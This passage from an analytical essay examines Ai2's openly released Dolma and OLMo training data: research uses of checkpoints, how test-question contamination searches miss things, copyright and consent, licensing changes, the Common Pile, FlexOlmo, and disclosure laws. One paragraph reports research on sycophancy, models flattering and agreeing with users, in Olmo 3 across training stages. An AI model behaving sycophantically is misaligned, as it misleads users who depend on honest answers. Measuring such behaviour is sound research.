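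Researchers have used intermediate checkpoints to study behaviour that final weights could not reveal. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 on subtraction problems after a series of examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could either subtract or continue the count. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its results on ordinary tests stayed steady. Access to the pretraining data let Wen and colleagues control these swings. They continued training on text selected according to its effect in the original run, and could hold the model to either behaviour.

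In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers usually blame the stage of post-training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. Across three model families, including Olmo 3, average sycophancy scores before that stage were already at least 92% of their later level. But Olmo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests between that point and its final version, with its score on one rising from 79.6% to 93.5%, so its later training also contributed. Yang and colleagues could make this comparison with only the weights from each stage, but they needed the training data to look for the datasets responsible, and their evidence on those is only suggestive.

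### How much a search can miss

Soldaini and colleagues conceded that nobody can read all of Dolma, but none of the studies above required anyone to. Each began with a specific question and a way to search for the answer. However, somebody has to think of the question, and each search method misses some things.

Exact matching can cover a whole corpus but misses anything reworded. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several standard methods for removing test questions from training data, including Olmo 3's, on the equivalent questions they had found. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents, and all the methods together caught 0.57% of the MBPP equivalents. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method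 at ranking the true source first, because each new name broke the match.

Searching by meaning finds more matches than searching for exact text, but it takes more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed eight powerful processors for about two days to convert 260 gigabytes of text, which covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data. Their automated judge also missed 30% of one kind of equivalent. Such a search can prove that a corpus contains something, but it can seldom prove that something is absent. A complete index can prove either, but only for an exact string.

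### Whether the findings apply to closed models

Most of the public uses closed models, and findings about small open models may not hold for closed ones. Soldaini and colleagues imitated known recipes in Dolma to answer this objection, which was reasonable for the recipes that developers had published by 2023. But they admitted that no single corpus could represent every developer's practices, and that many models had trained on material Ai2 could not obtain or redistribute.

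The answer is weaker now because Ai2 has abandoned most of the original recipe and closed developers have not published theirs, so outsiders cannot measure the resemblance. Spiesberger and colleagues pointed out that some training runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens, about ten times the size of Dolma, and that developers now often rephrase text to produce more of it. They expect closed corpora to contain more disguised test questions than they found in Olmo 3's data, which is plausible, but they could not check it. Olmo 3's data, which includes a lot of synthetic text, is probably a better stand-in for closed corpora than Dolma.

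Findings also may not carry over between model sizes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models with 150 million parameters mostly came to produce programs like TinyGSM's, while models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data, tended to produce ordinary language. If a result can change between two models this small, researchers should be cautious about extending it to models hundreds of times larger. Wen and colleagues found more continuity across sizes. Larger models did better on the easier tests but showed the same sudden swings on harder ones. The swings also appeared in Apertus, a fully open model from another developer.

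How far a finding transfers to other models also depends on what it is about. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) offers a framework for deciding when a closed model is adequate for research and when a more open one is needed. Researchers can discover a mechanism in an open model and then test it on others, as Spiesberger and colleagues did when they showed that disguised test questions also raised the scores of Qwen models. But their experiment could not show how many such questions Alibaba had already included in Qwen's training data. Outsiders can learn from OLMo what to look for in a closed corpus and how to search for it, but the company that holds the corpus has to run the search or give them access.

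## What limits the release of training data

To release its training data, a developer has to republish other people's writing. This requires money and either the writers' permission or a legal basis for republishing without it. Ai2 has run into both legal and financial limits.

### Copyright

Dolma excludes Books3, the most disputed collection of books, and includes several suitably licensed sources, such as open-access papers, open source code and Wikipedia. Soldaini and colleagues accepted that its large web crawls may still contain copyrighted works, and said that no existing tool could reliably find these in a corpus of Dolma's size.

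In its *Response to Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comments* (2023), Ai2 told the US Copyright Office that "much or most" of its training data was copyrighted, since copyright automatically covers any original web page, paper or piece of code. The eight signatories included Soldaini, Lo and Ali Farhadi, then Ai2's chief executive. Dolma held more than five billion documents at the time, and Ai2 thought it impossible to identify every author and ask permission. It relied instead on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and asked the Office or Congress to declare training on copyrighted material presumptively fair.

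Ai2 relied mainly on two cases that the Authors Guild brought against HathiTrust and Google over scanned library books. To build searchable databases, the defendants had copied tens of millions of books without permission. An appeals court found this lawful because searching books serves a very different purpose from reading them, and because the short snippets in Google's results largely did not replace the books. Ai2 argued that training also has a different purpose, that it requires copying whole works, and that the public sees none of the original text during training.

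This argument fits training much better than it fits publishing a corpus. Google showed its users snippets, whereas anyone can download Dolma's documents and read them. Soldaini and colleagues pointed out that their cleaning makes the corpus a poor substitute for the originals, and probably no one would use Dolma to read the news. But the cleaning leaves most of an article's words in place.

Ai2 also suggested extra questions for judging fair use, including whether a developer distributes training material only in a form that software can read and people cannot. Dolma would do badly on that question because it is plain text, while a corpus that did well would be hard to scrutinise. By this reasoning, a company that keeps its corpus secret has a better copyright defence than a nonprofit that publishes one.

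### Consent and removal

Fair use might settle whether Ai2 legally needed permission, but not whether it should have asked. Soldaini and colleagues did not get consent from the people whose writing or personal details might be in Dolma, and they did not contact the writers. They noted that website owners could see in their server logs when Common Crawl's software had visited. An owner could tell from those logs that somebody had copied a page, but not that it would end up in a training corpus. The team took advice from lawyers and from an ethics committee with outside members.

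The Dolma paper also considers data stewardship, data trusts and licensing schemes, which would let owners state their interests or agree explicitly to AI training. Soldaini and colleagues argued that no leading model had been trained on data collected in these ways, so a corpus built on them would be less representative of current practice. They promised to consider such schemes for later versions as others adopted them. Their argument is reasonable for researchers who want to study existing models, but it is a weak answer to a writer who objects to current practice itself, because every developer could wait for the others to change first.

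Many writers object that developers take their work without permission or payment to build systems that may compete with them. Website owners similarly complain that they put pages online for visitors to read and had no say in this later use, and they increasingly restrict crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, examined 14,000 web domains that supply C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, checking each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Within a year, new robots.txt restrictions had closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, and about 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

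Ai2 told the Copyright Office that developers who respect such opt-outs deserve more favourable treatment. But an opt-out affects only later crawls. Google began letting website owners refuse AI training in September 2023, months after Common Crawl collected the last snapshot used in Dolma.

Ai2 offered a removal form for text already in the corpus. The early dataset card described it as a way to report documents containing a particular person's information. The data sheet more broadly invited creators to get in touch if they wanted data "from or about them removed". Each Common Crawl document includes the address of its original page, so a reported page is easy to locate. People first have to discover that their data is in Dolma, which they could not do if the corpus were secret.

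Deleting a document from Ai2's copy does not remove it from copies already downloaded, from Common Crawl's archive or from the original web page, and it does not affect models trained before the deletion. Each deletion also makes the published corpus a slightly less exact record of what OLMo was trained on. Soldaini and colleagues said they would accept some loss of reproducibility where the harm to a person was significant. That seems the right priority, though they set no threshold for "significant".

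### From restricted terms to an open licence

Ai2 first released Dolma under its own ImpACT licence. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks* reported that Ai2 initially designed the ImpACT licences for OLMo. Ai2 rated each release as low, medium or high risk, and the terms depended on that rating, not on whether the release was a dataset or a model. It rated Dolma as medium risk. To get access, users had to accept the terms and complete a form with their name, affiliation, location, email address and intended use. Access was then automatic, according to the dataset card. According to McKay, the prohibited uses included military applications, surveillance and disinformation.

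In April 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a standard open data licence, which the allenai/dolma repository still lists.

| | ImpACT, from August 2023 | ODC-BY, from April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the corpus unchanged | Forbidden | Allowed with attribution |
| Restrictions on use | Yes, and they passed to derivatives | None |
| Publishing a derivative | Required a public impact report | Requires attribution; any licence will do |

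Ai2 said it changed Dolma's licence because researchers had reported uses for the corpus that needed more flexible terms. People who had already downloaded the corpus could use it under the new licence without downloading it again.

The old restrictions may not have achieved much. Ai2 had told the Copyright Office that there was "no clear or agreed method" of enforcing responsible AI licences, and that going to court would not be enough to deter misuse. Yet in the same submission it proposed that releasing data under such a licence should count in favour of fair use, a proposed advantage that it gave up by dropping ImpACT.

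The change also affected two protections for people whose text is in the corpus. In 2023, Soldaini and colleagues said that in exceptional cases they might email everyone who had signed the licence about a critical update. The 2024 data sheet omits that sentence and leaves users to track versions themselves. It still includes the assurance that "through our license we restrict what users can do with this data", although the paper it belongs to announces the release under ODC-BY.

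Dolma's open licence, ODC-BY, covers rights in the database as a collection, but Ai2 could not license the copyright in pages that other people wrote. Anyone who trains on Dolma still needs fair use or a similar exception for those pages.

### The cost of data that can be released

A developer with money can buy text instead of crawling the web for it. On Interconnects, Soldaini said that people regularly offered to sell datasets to Ai2, but refused when the team asked whether it could release the data. (This attribution relies on the speaker labels in the podcast's unreliable transcript.) Ai2 could have acquired plenty of text if it had been willing to keep it unpublished.

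A publisher can license an archive privately to one developer after another, but once one buyer has posted it online, the rest have little reason to pay. An open developer would therefore have to compensate the publisher for the lost sales, and a nonprofit would be bidding against companies that don't need the right to release the text. So Ai2's commitment to openness can keep it from getting good text even when it can afford a private license.

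Openness also takes staff time. Lo explained that the team had to study each data source carefully and also make sure it could still share the result. Lambert then asked whether a laboratory that kept its data private could make faster progress, and the transcript attributes an emphatic yes to Lo. Groeneveld said he would love to publish even the failed training runs, but somebody would have to convert the checkpoints, open up the logs and explain what each run had been for, and something else always seemed more pressing.

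### Using only openly licensed text

One way round the copyright problem is to train only on text that anyone may republish. In 2023, Ai2 called this "untenable". It cited a count of 228 billion tokens of suitable text, under a tenth of Dolma, and predicted that a model trained on so little would be less capable. It also feared that a narrow corpus could make bias worse. (Ai2 called this text "non-copyrighted", but much of it is under copyright with a licence that permits reuse.)

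Two years later, Soldaini co-authored *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a project that found far more text. Its eight-terabyte collection comes from 30 sources, including research papers, code, books, government documents and transcripts of speech. The team accepted only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This excluded text under Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

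Checking the licences was much of the work. People often repost a work under a licence they had no right to grant, so Kandpal and colleagues avoided sources whose licence information looked unreliable. For web pages, they searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices and then checked the largest sites by hand. They also left out text generated by models trained on unlicensed data. They could not rule out mistakes, but if an author objected, they could show their reason for including the source.

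To test the collection, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They filtered the text first and repeated the better sources to reach those totals. The models performed about as well as Meta's first Llama and Llama 2 at the same size, which had used similar amounts of computing. The Comma models did particularly well on tests of knowledge and programming, but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, perhaps because people seldom put an open licence on blogs and hobby pages. Qwen3, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored much higher.

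Ai2's judgment of "untenable" was therefore too pessimistic for the kind of model it was building in 2023. It is less clear whether openly licensed text could support a much larger model, since Comma's developers were already repeating sources at two trillion tokens.

The Common Pile meets both parts of the Dolma paper's definition of openness, and on a firmer legal basis. Researchers can use it to study memorisation or the effects of filtering, but it is a poor proxy for a closed corpus built mostly from ordinary web pages. It also comes closer to having creators' consent, but somebody who chose an open licence in 2010 agreed to reuse in general and probably never thought about language models.

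### Contributing to a model without publishing the data

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, again including Soldaini, 2025) is meant for owners who would let a model learn from their text but will not hand it over. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which parts of the model have several versions, called experts, and a small component, the router, selects which experts process each token.

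Ai2 first trains an ordinary model on public data and gives every owner a copy. The owner adds a new expert beside the public one and trains it on the private text, while the public expert and the shared parts of the model stay fixed. The owner then sends back the expert, along with a list of numbers that helps the router identify text suited to that expert. The text never leaves the owner's computers. Because each expert was trained with the same fixed model, Ai2 can join them into one model without training them together, which normally would not work. If an owner later withdraws, Ai2 deletes that expert and the others still work.

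Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven specialised datasets, including news, creative writing, code and academic papers. On 31 tests, the combined models scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the model trained only on public data, and about 10% higher than earlier methods of merging models. The largest combined model had 37 billion parameters, of which it used 20 billion at a time. The researchers had assembled the seven datasets themselves as stand-ins for private ones. The results are good evidence that the technique works, but it is still unclear whether publishers or hospitals would take part. A data owner would also need enough computing power to train an expert with billions of parameters.

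Dolma's removal form can take data out of the collection, but withdrawal in FlexOlmo also removes the data's effect on the model. It works only for a whole dataset, and only where Ai2 still controls the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep the expert trained on the withdrawn data. The weights can also leak some text. Shi and colleagues extracted about 0.7% of the training passages they tested, and suggested that data owners worried about leakage train with formal privacy protections.

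Keeping training data private prevents most of the scrutiny that Dolma allows. Outsiders cannot search an owner's text for test questions, personal information or passages that the model has repeated. OLMoTrace could match an answer to the public data but would miss a source in a private set, and outsiders could not repeat the filtering. Even if the owner described the data honestly and in detail, readers would have to take the description on trust, as they do with closed models.

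With FlexOlmo, researchers can switch off the expert trained on a particular dataset and see how the answers change, which is direct evidence of what that dataset contributed. With an ordinary model, they would have to train it again without the data. This test can help them learn which private collection affected an answer, but not which document did, or whether that document was accurate.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

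Two laws now require even unwilling developers to disclose some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, they must name the large public datasets they used, list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped by volume, and describe any licensed, user or synthetic data in more general terms. Smaller companies may list fewer domains, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate size, any cleaning, and whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic text. Soldaini and colleagues define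 openness as both sharing the data and documenting it. Neither law requires sharing, and both require only some of the documentation, because a developer can comply without publishing filter thresholds, removal rates or the results of data ablations. Site owners could still learn from the European summary that a company had scraped their domain.

### The departures from Ai2

GeekWire reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft by May 2026. They included Farhadi, Hajishirzi and the core of the OLMo team: Soldaini, Lo, Groeneveld and Pete Walsh, the OLMo 2 paper's first author. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that they were in Mustafa Suleyman's Superintelligence team, working on its core mission and on post-training. The team is developing advanced systems for areas such as health care and energy, and Microsoft wants to depend less on OpenAI's models.

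In March, when Ai2 announced Farhadi's departure, its board chair, Bill Hilf, called the cost of "extreme-scale open model research" extraordinary and said such work was very hard to do inside a nonprofit. The board had to consider whether keeping pace with companies that spend billions on infrastructure was the best use of charitable funds. Hilf was describing the cost of competing at the frontier, most of which a closed developer also has to pay. His remarks are therefore evidence about who can afford to train very large models in the open, but little evidence about what it costs to publish a smaller model's data.

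Ai2's main funder also changed. It is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen, Ai2's late founder, left instructions to create. Ai2 used to receive an overall annual budget but now has to submit proposals. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the funding change had played a role in the exits, but the article gives no reasons from Soldaini or the other researchers. A spokesperson for the foundation had said earlier that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same".

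Ai2 described the exits as "a small number of departures" and said it was still developing "a fully open AI ecosystem". As evidence, it pointed to a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Noah Smith, one of Dolma's authors, leads that project and has stayed at Ai2. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said in May that Ai2 would emphasise longer-term research, open models and scientific applications, and that Allen had always wanted the work done "in the open".
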